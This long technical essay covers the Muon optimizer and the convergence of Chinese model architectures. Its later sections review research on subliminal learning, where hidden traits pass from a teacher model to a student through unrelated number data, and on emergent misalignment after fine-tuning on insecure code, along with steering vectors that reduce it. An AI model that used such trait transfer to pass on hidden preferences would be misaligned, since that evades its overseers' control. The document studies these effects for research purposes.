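Moonshot compared its matched Muon and AdamW models about a fifth of the way through Moonlight's planned training, when the learning rate was still high. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Muon is fast early in training and slow later. Orthogonalization discards the gradient's overall size, so Muon takes steps of the same length whether it is far from a solution or close to one, and it overshoots when it is close. Lowering the learning rate during training reduces the problem but also gives up some of the early speed. The paper's language-model example used a very small body of text, so it may be weak evidence about runs of trillions of tokens.

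Larger tests are more favorable to Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the optimizers on two models, one with 30 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, and its lead grew when each training step used more text. Both models combine attention with Mamba layers, and one small set of weights in those layers trained better with AdamW. The best optimizer can therefore depend on the architecture, which makes it harder to study either one alone.

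#### Switching optimizers for fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned both models, one pretrained with Muon and the other with AdamW, using each optimizer. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the Muon-pretrained model scored 68.0 when fine-tuned with Muon and 64.9 with AdamW. The AdamW-pretrained model scored 64.6 when fine-tuned with AdamW and 62.1 with Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reproduces the loss from mismatched optimizers in smaller models and presents evidence that the mismatch disrupts what a model learned in pretraining.

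This matters for safety tests like those of Schreiber and Goldstein, which fine-tune different models on the same bad data. Using one optimizer for all of them could do more damage to the models that were pretrained with the other one, which would make the comparison unfair. Qu and colleagues found that adapters, which Schreiber and Goldstein used, reduce the problem.

### MuonClip and the training of Kimi K2

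Moonshot next used Muon for Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion per token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that attention scores grew too large more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a test model with 53 billion weights, the largest scores soon exceeded 1,000. Because softmax takes the exponential of each score, a token that scores just ten points above the others gets almost all the attention. Scores above 1,000 often cause sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes ruin a training run.

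One existing remedy caps the attention scores, but the products of queries and keys can still grow too large before the cap applies. Another rescales queries and keys to a standard length. This second remedy doesn't suit MLA, which K2 shares with DeepSeek-V3, because MLA never builds the full keys while generating text.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. Muon with weight decay, rescaled updates and QK-Clip is called MuonClip. After each Muon step, QK-Clip works as follows:

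1. For each attention head, it takes the largest score S that the head produced in the current batch.
2. If S is 100 or less, it leaves the head alone.
3. If S is higher, it calculates γ = 100/S and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each.

A score is a query times a key, so scaling each by √γ multiplies the score by γ. If a head's largest score is 400, γ is 0.25, so clipping halves the query and key weights, and the same inputs would now give a score of 100. Clipping happens after the step, so it doesn't change how that step's update is calculated.

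In MLA, all heads share the part of the key that encodes position, so shrinking it would also affect heads that don't need clipping. QK-Clip therefore leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ.

K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 230,000 steps of 67 million tokens each, without a spike in the loss. The largest attention scores quickly rose to the limit of 100, stayed there for roughly the first 30% of training, and then fell on their own. Moonshot reports that QK-Clip did not harm performance in smaller experiments. It also used Muon for K2's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which avoids the mismatch between optimizers.

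### What DeepSeek changed

*DeepSeek-V4* gives faster learning and more stable training as the reasons for adopting Muon. DeepSeek kept Moonshot's weight decay and rescaled updates but changed the Newton-Schulz procedure. It runs eight steps with the original coefficients and then two with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5. The last two steps settle the singular values at 1 instead of leaving them between about 0.7 and 1.1. The extra steps also strengthen weaker directions. By the same arithmetic as before, a direction that starts at 0.0001 ends close to 1 after DeepSeek's ten steps, compared with 0.05 after five. It isn't clear that the extra steps improve the model, since Liu and colleagues found that ten steps of the original procedure gave a more accurate result than five but did not improve performance.

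V4 doesn't need QK-Clip because DeepSeek normalizes queries and compressed cache entries just before comparing them, which keeps the attention scores from growing without limit. DeepSeek can do this because V4's attention uses each compressed entry directly as a key.

DeepSeek still used AdamW for some of V4's weights, then reduced its role further in the next model, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes:

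| Weights | V4 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Most matrices inside the layers | Muon | Muon |
| Query and key matrices | Muon | Muon, separately for each head |
| Token embeddings and prediction head | AdamW | Sinkhorn-balanced updates |
| Normalization weights | AdamW | AdamW |
| Biases and gating factors of the hyper-connections | AdamW | AdamW |

The token embedding table turns each token into its first vector, and the prediction head turns the last vector into scores for the next token. Splitting the query and key matrices by head lets Muon equalize directions within each head instead of across all heads at once. DeepSeek found that this works better than ordinary Muon.

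Sinkhorn balancing alternately rescales the rows and columns of an update until they all have about the same typical size. Each row of the embedding table belongs to one token, so a rare token's row moves about as far as a common token's, unless its gradient is close to zero, in which case the procedure skips it. DeepSeek reports that the method beats Adam and uses less memory, because it needs only one running total per weight.

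### Which patterns each optimizer learns first

The theory of how Muon affects learning comes mostly from simple networks. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon that orthogonalizes exactly and has no momentum. They start from a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps, so that its output is W₂W₁x. The data contain several patterns, each a link between an input direction and an output direction, with a strength s. The theorems can be put informally like this:

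- **Gradient descent** learns the patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The wait for each pattern is proportional to 1/s.
- **Simplified Muon** learns all the patterns at once and at the same speed. Each one is complete after a time proportional to √s, so the weakest finish first.

Dragutinović and colleagues credit the Muon result to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. Both theorems assume squared error, very small starting weights and infinitely small steps.

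These times follow from a short calculation. Suppose each layer holds a pattern with weight a, so the network reproduces it with strength a². Under gradient descent, a changes at the rate a(s − a²), where s is the pattern's target strength. While a is tiny, this rate is roughly s·a, so a grows exponentially at rate s. A pattern with s = 10 therefore starts to grow noticeably about 100 times sooner than one with s = 0.1. Under simplified Muon, a grows at a constant rate of 1 whatever the value of s, so a² reaches s at time √s. The weak pattern is complete at 0.32 units of time and the strong one at 3.2.

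In this network, both methods learn the same patterns if they run long enough. If training stops early, gradient descent will have learned only the strongest patterns, while Muon will have partly learned all of them. The order of learning also matters in networks where several solutions fit the data, because a strong pattern learned first can shape how the network represents later ones. Dragutinović and colleagues also prove a similar result for a simplified form of attention, in which gradient descent learns the heads one by one and simplified Muon learns them together. Their experiments with ordinary networks suggest that learning everything at once can sometimes worsen generalization.

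Facts that appear rarely in a language model's training data are weak patterns in this sense. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) studies a model that memorizes pairs of items, some common and some rare, and likewise finds that Muon makes equal progress on both. It also reports that small language models learn rare items better with Muon.

However, the theorems compare Muon with gradient descent, while developers of large models choose between Muon and AdamW. Shen and colleagues describe a separate proof by Wang and colleagues that Muon learns common and rare items more evenly than Adam, but that proof also uses a simple memory model.

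Qu and colleagues compare the two more directly, using sign descent, which keeps only the signs of the gradient, as a stand-in for Adam. They study a single training example with input x and target y, which a matrix W fits if Wx = y. Starting from W = 0, sign descent reaches the solution whose largest entry is as small as possible, while simplified Muon reaches the one whose largest singular value is as small as possible. If x is (3, 1) and y is 4, sign descent ends at W = (1, 1) and simplified Muon at W = (1.2, 0.4). Both solutions fit the example exactly, but for a new input of (0, 1), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.4.

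Plain gradient descent would also end at (1.2, 0.4), so it matches Muon on this problem, although the two learn in a different order in the two-layer network. A difference between Muon and gradient descent may not hold between Muon and AdamW.

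## Which design choices still set the Chinese developers apart?

DeepSeek and Moonshot now both train with Muon, and they have begun to share attention designs. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, use many of the same methods. If this convergence continues, a customer who picks two models for their different architectures may lose that difference at the next upgrade.

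### The main releases since late 2024

The attention types in the table come mainly from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey by Alibaba researchers, and most of the other details come from the developers. GQA (grouped-query attention) is full attention in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Gated DeltaNet is the linear attention that Moonshot refined into KDA. A dash means the table lacks that detail, though the developer may have published it.

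| Date | Model | Attention | Weights used per token (billions) | Routed experts used per layer | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | MLA | 37 of 671 | 8 of 256 | AdamW |
| Jan 2025 | MiniMax-Text-01 | Lightning and full, 7:1 | 46 of 456 | 2 of 32 | AdamW |
| May 2025 | Qwen3-235B | GQA | 22 of 235 | 8 of 128 | — |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | MLA | 32 of 1,040 | 8 of 384 | Muon |
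| Oct 2025 | MiniMax-M2 | GQA | 10 of 230 | 8 of 256 | — |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MLA with DSA | 37 of 671 | 8 of 256 | — |
| Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | MLA with DSA | 40 of 744 | — of 256 | Muon, per head |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CSA and HCA | 49 of 1,600 | 6 of — | Muon |
| Jun 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | MSA in 57 of 60 layers | 23 of 428 | — | — |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | KDA and MLA, 69:24 | 104 of 2,800 | 16 of 896 | Muon, per head |
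| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Gated DeltaNet and GQA, 3:1 | 95 of 2,400 | — | — |
| Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA and DSA, 34:11 | 18 of 320 | — | — |
| Sep 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Revised CSA | 16 of 552 | — | Muon, per head |
| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | KDA and DSA, 69:24 | 104 of 2,800 | As K3 | As K3 in pretraining |

All of these models use mixtures of experts, and the 2026 models use only about 3% to 6% of their weights for each token. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion weights per token when generating text but only 8 billion when processing a prompt. Attention designs vary much more, both between developers and from one release to the next.

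### How methods spread

*Kimi K2* describes a model with much the same layout as DeepSeek-V3. It has MLA and 61 layers, but half as many attention heads and 384 routed experts per layer instead of 256. Other methods have moved between developers since then:

| Method | Earlier use | Later use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Sep 2025 | GLM-5, Feb 2026 | 5 months |
| Muon applied per head | GLM-5, Feb 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Sep 2026 | 7 months |
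| KDA | Kimi Linear, Oct 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash, Aug 2026 | 10 months |
| Muon with weight decay | Moonlight, Feb 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, Apr 2026 | 14 months |

Training a large model takes months, so the later developers must have chosen these methods well before releasing their models. GLM-5.3-Flash combines several of the methods, and Raschka describes it as a hybrid of Moonshot's KDA and DeepSeek's MLA and DSA that also uses mHC, DeepSeek's way of passing information between layers.

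Some designs disappear because their own developers drop them. MiniMax moved from linear attention to full attention in October 2025 and to sparse attention eight months later. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a diagram that the company's head of research and development, Skyler Miao, posted shortly before the M3 release. In the diagram, sparse attention processes the prompt 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast at one million tokens. DeepSeek replaced V4's mix of CSA and HCA after about five months.

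#### When borrowed parts don't fit

According to *GLM-5* (2026), DeepSeek's MLA initially did worse than GQA when Zhipu trained both with Muon. To fix this, Zhipu applied Muon separately to each head's part of the query, key and value matrices.

| Test | GQA | MLA | MLA, Muon per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 79.6 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 53.3 | 48.9 | 51.8 |
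| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.6 | 46.2 | 45.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 38.5 | 33.5 | 36.7 |

Zhipu concludes that MLA now matches GQA, but MLA still trails on three of these four tests. The gap was larger on most of the four with ordinary Muon. The change also kept attention scores stable without the clipping that Moonshot needed for K2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites both GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence for applying Muon per head.

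#### Adding sparse attention to a finished model

DSA spreads quickly partly because developers can add it late in training. Zhipu followed the two-stage procedure DeepSeek used for V3.2 but used only 20 billion tokens in the second stage, compared with DeepSeek's 944 billion. Those 20 billion tokens are less than 0.1% of GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens.

Zhipu compared the versions with and without DSA on texts of 128,000 tokens. The version with DSA scored higher on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage (86.0 to 79.7), but lower on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different passages (63.0 to 66.3). After Zhipu fine-tuned both versions on the same data, they tied in training loss and on Zhipu's benchmarks. This is close to a matched comparison of two kinds of attention, but it measures only ability.

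Linear attention was harder to add than DSA. Zhipu replaced half of the full-attention layers in a 9-billion-weight model with Gated DeltaNet and trained it on another 190 billion tokens. Its score on RULER, a set of long-context tests, fell from 75.3 to 64.0 at 128,000 tokens. A simpler version that reused more of the original weights reached 67.0. In a separate model, adding DSA lowered the score by only 0.35 points at the same length.

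Zhipu calls DSA "lossless by construction" because every earlier token stays available for selection. But the HotpotQA score suggests that the tokens an indexer leaves out may sometimes matter.

Six months after GLM-5, Zhipu used linear attention in about three quarters of GLM-5.3-Flash's layers. The earlier tests don't rule out this design, because they used a model converted after it had learned to rely on full attention. A model trained with linear layers from the start may learn to use them better.

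### Kimi K3.1 Pro switches to sparse attention

Kimi K3 had 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, and the MLA layers could read the whole text. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro keeps the KDA layers but replaces all 24 MLA layers with DSA layers, which read at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token. In a text of one million tokens, that is about one position in 490.

Once a text is much longer than 2,048 tokens, each layer in K3.1 Pro either reads only a selection of it or relies on a fixed-size summary.

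Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot used substantially more computation for post-training than it had for K3, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. K3 and K3.1 Pro differ in both attention and post-training, so comparing their behavior can't separate the effects of the two. DeepSeek's V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp are a better pair for separating these effects.

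K3.1 Pro now resembles GLM-5.3-Flash, which also has about three KDA layers for every DSA layer. Suppose a company chose GLM-5 and Kimi K3 in July because one used sparse attention and the other mostly linear attention. If it then moved to GLM-5.3-Flash and K3.1 Pro, it would lose that difference after one model generation, because both new models use nearly the same mix.

### More variety, less of it tied to one developer

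*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* concludes that attention designs are diversifying rather than converging. In its inventory, 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 combine two or more kinds of attention, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and none of the 6 earlier ones. By my count, 9 of the 2026 releases have linear-attention layers.

This is consistent with methods spreading between developers. More kinds of layer are in use than before, but it is harder to tell who built a model from the kind it uses. The percentages describe the models chosen for the survey, not the whole market.

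The developers still differ in how they handle the cache and token positions. DeepSeek merges several tokens into one cache entry, while MiniMax selects blocks from an uncompressed cache. Kimi K3 uses RoPE, the rotation that encodes a token's position, in none of its layers. Raschka knows of no other frontier model that omits it entirely. Kimi K3's KDA layers can still track token order because they process tokens in sequence and let older content fade.

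K3 also has attention residuals, which let a layer draw more on some earlier layers than on others instead of receiving the plain sum of their outputs. Raschka notes that they improve loss and benchmark scores slightly but consistently, and add about 4% overhead in training and about 2% when the model runs.

### Open Western models

In many Western models with published designs, some layers attend only to recent text and the others attend to the full context. Google's Gemma 4 has four or five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alternates full-attention layers with layers that attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and it uses 4 of 128 experts per layer. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses sliding windows in three of every four layers and has no mixture of experts. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B also combines local and global attention. Mistral Medium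 3.5, from France, has a simpler design that uses grouped-query attention (GQA) throughout.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 is closer to the Chinese hybrids because it combines full attention with Mamba layers, which also carry a fixed-size state. Kimi K3's compressed experts are essentially the same as those in Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka, so Chinese and American developers share some methods.

In the survey's inventory, every model with MLA, learned selection of earlier tokens, or linear attention based on the delta rule comes from a Chinese developer. These are the clearest differences from published Western designs. But the inventory covers only four Western families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Nemotron), so it can't rule out Western exceptions. It also doesn't record optimizers, so it can't show how widely Western developers use Muon.

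### What nobody can compare

The survey includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published little about the architectures and optimizers of their leading models, so outsiders can't measure how far Chinese designs differ from theirs. These companies may also use sparse attention or Muon, or methods that nobody has published.

Western developers' open models are a poor guide to their closed ones. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash in the same month, one with DSA in every layer and the other mostly with KDA. Two models with nearly the same name can differ that much, so Gemma 4 is weak evidence about Gemini. A company that uses a closed Western model to check a Chinese one can't assume either that the two architectures differ or that they are alike.

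### What all these models share

The models in the first table all learn mainly through next-token prediction and gradient-based training, and they all share residual connections between layers. Even mHC and attention residuals only change how the layers' outputs combine. The survey also finds that all 11 high-performing open models it compares, including the mostly linear ones, keep some way to look up earlier text directly.

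Several developers have added multi-token prediction to their training objective. A small extra module learns to guess tokens further ahead, which gives the model an additional training signal and can speed up generation. DeepSeek has used it since V3, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* also tests it. Zhipu uses three of these modules with shared weights. With four guesses per attempt, GLM-5 generated an average of 2.76 tokens and DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 2.55.

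The developers' post-training methods are similar too. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trains one model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the new model writes itself, a method called on-policy distillation. Zhipu also starts with examples, then applies reinforcement learning for reasoning, for tasks that require taking actions, and for general use. It uses on-policy distillation throughout to keep later stages from erasing what the model learned earlier. These similar methods give models with different attention mechanisms another reason to behave alike, though their behavior may still differ because each developer chooses its own examples and rewards.

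## Do different architectures learn the same things from the same text?

The released Chinese models differ in training data and post-training as well as attention, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture. To isolate it, researchers usually study small models, and most compare a transformer with Mamba. Like Kimi K3's linear-attention layers, Mamba keeps a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache. It is only a rough stand-in for K3, which updates its state differently and also has full-attention layers.

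### Predicting the next word

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained six copies each of Pythia (a transformer), Mamba, and RWKV (a modern recurrent network), using a different random seed for each copy. Models of different architectures that shared a seed read the same passages in the same order, and all 18 models used the same tokenizer. The models are small, with 130 to 169 million weights and about two billion tokens of training text. The researchers also included existing transformers with up to 12 billion weights, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

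The researchers recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to one word in each of about 78,000 sentences. They then tried to predict those probabilities from three simple heuristics:

- Frequency is how common the word is in the training text.
- 5-gram probability is how often the word follows the four words before it. For "day" in "the end of the day", it is the count of the whole phrase divided by the count of "the end of the". If the phrase never occurs, the calculation falls back on a shorter one, with a penalty.
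- Semantic similarity is how close the word's meaning is to that of the earlier words in the sentence. A separate program gives every word a vector, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the earlier words.

A linear regression combined the three:

log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ · log(frequency) + b₂ · log(5-gram probability) + b₃ · similarity

This formula fits best early in training, when a model has learned little more than which words are common. At that point it explains between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then gets worse as the model learns patterns that the heuristics miss, but the formula still explains at least half of the variance at the end of training.

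All three architectures went through the same phases in training. Their predictions first followed word frequency, then depended less on frequency and more on longer phrases, and finally settled. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, any two of the 18 models also made similar predictions, with a correlation of at least 0.93 between their log-probabilities, even when their architectures differed.

Two models can show a correlation that high and still make opposite choices. Suppose one model starts its reply to a borderline request with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time, and another does the reverse. Each word's log-probability then differs between the models by only ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. By comparison, the log-probabilities of a word with a 50% chance and a word with a one in 100,000 chance differ by 10.8. Differences that large between ordinary words mostly determine the correlation,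 so the reversed choice would hardly change it.

The test sentences also leave out the situations that matter most here. Michaelov and colleagues removed sentences that a classifier rated as possibly toxic. They also gave the models only one sentence at a time, but Mamba and a transformer should differ most on long texts, where Mamba's fixed-size state has to drop some details. The phases are also a coarse measure. They look the same in models trained on two different text collections, yet Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining data substantially changes how well a model does on later tests.

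### Features inside the models

Two models can make similar predictions through different internal computations. Researchers compare these computations by looking at the models' activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer for each token. The individual numbers in a vector rarely have a clear meaning, because a model can represent more concepts than the vector has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a combination of a few "features" from a long list:

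f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x but penalizes large values of f, so f_i is zero for most features on any given token. The active features are often easy to interpret. For example, one may be active only on digits.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders to compare a Pythia model with 160 million weights and a Mamba model with 130 million, both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. They then repeated the search in two easier settings.

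| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia and a Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Even when the model is the same, the correlation is only 0.81, so much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. Switching from Pythia to Mamba lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. That may slightly understate the difference, because this Mamba model has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so twice as many features that could match.

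The best matches are mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Refusing a harmful request presumably depends on complex features, so the average probably overstates how similar the two models are in the features that matter for dispositions. But complex features also match less well between two Pythia models trained with different random seeds, so architecture isn't the only cause.

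Wang and colleagues also found that both models complete repeated phrases by much the same method, though with different components. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later says "Harry", a good model predicts "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head adds information about the previous token to each token, and a later head finds a token that came after "Harry" and copies it. Mamba, which has no attention heads, uses a step that mixes each token with the few before it. This step combines "Harry" and "Potter" and writes the pair into the state, and the model retrieves it when "Harry" appears again.

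*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers measured the overlap between two features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers chose 0.35 as the cutoff for "aligned" after seeing that range. They also didn't check how much overlap to expect by chance, and two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would reach 0.35.

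### Different overall shape, similar neighborhoods

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared larger models, with 1.4 to 7 billion weights. It first examined how activations vary across about 500,000 tokens. In transformers, much of the variation is along a single direction, while in Mamba models it is spread far more evenly. Attention seems to cause the difference. In Jamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, the single direction becomes more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that follow.

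The researchers then used nearest-neighbor matching to test whether two models place the same tokens close together. For each of 10,000 tokens, they found the ten closest tokens in each model and counted how many were on both lists. Seven shared tokens gave a score of 0.7. Transformers and Mamba models overlapped strongly at corresponding depths. Pythia reached this level of agreement with Mamba after about 4% of its training, while its overall shape settled after about 25%.

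The difference in shape may have little effect on what the models learn. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained simple classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the activations. Removing the strongest directions reduced the classifiers' accuracy by about the same amount in both architectures, so the transformer's dominant direction doesn't seem to hold more of this information. In another test, compressing the activations at one layer changed both architectures' predictions by about the same amount, except at Mamba's last layer, where it changed them far more.

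The last layer also stands out in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026). Despite the title, four of the five models are transformers, and the fifth is Mamba. The researchers gave each model 160 short texts and averaged its activations over each text. Two models match on a text if its nearest neighbor among the other texts is the same in both. At the final layer, pairs of transformers matched on 38.8% of texts and pairs that included Mamba matched on 23.0%, while chance would give 0.6%. On a second set of texts, the rates were 47.4% and 30.6%. Three quarters of the way through the models, however, there was almost no gap between the two kinds of pairs.

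Mamba therefore differs most from the transformers just before it predicts a token. The reason is unclear. Three of the four transformers change their activations a lot in the last layer, and in similar ways, while Mamba changes its activations only a little. But the fourth, Qwen2.5, changes them even less, so attention alone doesn't explain the large changes.

Gabriel and colleagues tested only one Mamba model, so they can't tell whether the gap is due to its architecture or to something else about it. Their method may also exaggerate the gap. Averaging activations over all the tokens worked well for the transformers, but for Mamba, the last token's activations alone sorted the texts better than the average did. The researchers also fitted 20 linear maps, each translating one model's activations into another's, and the most accurate, at 97%, was between Mamba and a transformer. Mamba may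 contain much of the same information, arranged differently.

Even between two transformers, the closest match to a given text differs more than half the time. The two models have different developers, training data and sizes, any of which could contribute.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and researchers remove anything that isn't a plain number. A student trained on the remaining numbers then also prefers owls. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found that it worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights. This offers another way to compare models, because a trait should pass more easily between models that represent it in the same way.

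Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how subliminal learning works in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. When they instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal, the instruction shifted the model's activations by roughly the same vector, v, whatever the input. Adding v without the instruction, a technique called steering, had much the same effect. For example, v makes the model talk about cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes.

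A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning v, which also gives it the love of cats. In a model with different weights, v would have different side effects, so imitating the numbers needn't lead to v. The experiments support this explanation. Removing v from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Steering another model, OLMo, with its own version of the vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

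#### Changing one thing at a time

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which similarities between teacher and student are necessary for subliminal learning. They taught each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then trained students on 10,000 number sequences that the teacher generated. Control students learned from the numbers of a model without the preference. A run counted as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models did.

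The table shows their results for dogs. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of "dog" among successful runs, in percentage points. Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and OLMo-1B are transformers with 160 million, 410 million and about a billion weights.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 96.0% | 49.0 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 53.9% | 10.4 |
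| Different starting weights, same data order | 27.6% | 3.3 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 14.4% | 5.6 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 17.7% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14.0% | 2.5 |

Transfer still occurred after every change. Even between Pythia and OLMo, 774 of 5,520 runs succeeded, when chance would rarely produce more than 229, but transfer was far weaker than between copies of the same model. Most of the drop has little to do with architecture, because transfer between two Pythia models that differ only in their starting weights and data order succeeds about as rarely as transfer between Pythia and OLMo.

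The paper's summary table covers different animals for architectures and seeds, so its figures don't show that transfer is stronger between architectures. The median increase of 2.5 points for different architectures is for dogs alone, while the median of 0.8 for different starting weights and data order also includes cats, lions and pigs, for which the increases were much smaller.

The comparison between Pythia and OLMo doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, because the two models also differ in size and training text. Both use full attention, so the experiment can't show whether a trait would pass from a transformer to a model with linear attention.

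In a separate experiment with OLMo models and elephants, different pretraining text weakened transfer about as much as different starting weights did. Runs succeeded 86% of the time with the same model, 37% with different text, 48% with different starting weights, and 37% when both differed. The differences among the last three were not statistically significant.

Part of the signal may be how often the teacher uses each number, which is simpler than a hidden vector. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only these frequencies. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. The same trait can therefore leave different traces even when both models are transformers.

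Blank and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, because plain SGD failed in their experiments. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain SGD when they used a much higher learning rate. An apparent optimizer effect can depend on the optimizer's settings, as with the SGD recipes that Das and colleagues tested.

#### Distillation with full probabilities

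Student models pick up traits more easily when they learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek and Zhipu use in post-training. In the Pythia experiments, every student picked up the teacher's preference, and starting from the same weights as the teacher gave no consistent advantage. The preference also passed between different models in 26 of 30 combinations, including between two generations of Qwen.

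Much of this transfer happens through the probabilities the teacher assigns to animal names. A teacher model with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even in texts that never mention bears, and the student learns to do the same. Excluding animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect, and almost none remained between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

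Distilling one model into another will therefore probably transfer some of the teacher's preferences, even if the two models differ in design. If two developers used the same teacher, their models could share its flaws despite having different architectures. Both conclusions are extrapolations from small models and harmless preferences, and all of the models studied were transformers.

### A shared direction for bad behavior?

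*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) looked for a common vector behind emergent misalignment. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on the same examples of insecure code. Before fine-tuning, each model included unwanted code in 4 of its 115 answers to questions unrelated to programming. Afterward, the number was between 43 and 76, depending on the model.

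For each model, Syed calculated the difference between its average activations before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting this difference vector while the model answered reduced the number of answers with unwanted code by 21 to 51. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect in three of the four models, so the difference vector seems to be specific to this behavior. The result for Gemma was borderline.

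Syed then used a linear map to translate each model's vector into the activations of the other models. Six of the twelve translated vectors worked, reducing the behavior by 13 to 46 answers. But random vectors of the same length did about as well. A strong enough push in any of many directions may disrupt the behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that the four models share a direction for it.

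The test also measured only unwanted code. A model could stop adding code to its answers and still give harmful advice. All four models are transformers, so even a shared direction would not have shown that models with linear attention learn the same one.

### From similar representations to similar choices

Similar representations give some reason to expect different architectures to fail in similar ways. A model that has learned to refuse one request is likely to refuse others with similar activations. If two architectures group requests the same way, the same safety training would probably lead both to refuse many of the same new requests and to miss many of the same dangerous ones. This is plausible, but the similarity studies didn't test it.

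Even identical representations don't guarantee the same choice. In a simplified model, the decision to refuse depends on a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, while w and b are learned weights. If the score is above zero, the model refuses. Two models with the same h and w will treat borderline requests differently if their values of b differ. Post-training could shift b while leaving the model's representation of the request mostly unchanged. Schreiber and Goldstein's two fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had the same architecture and pretraining but behaved very differently.

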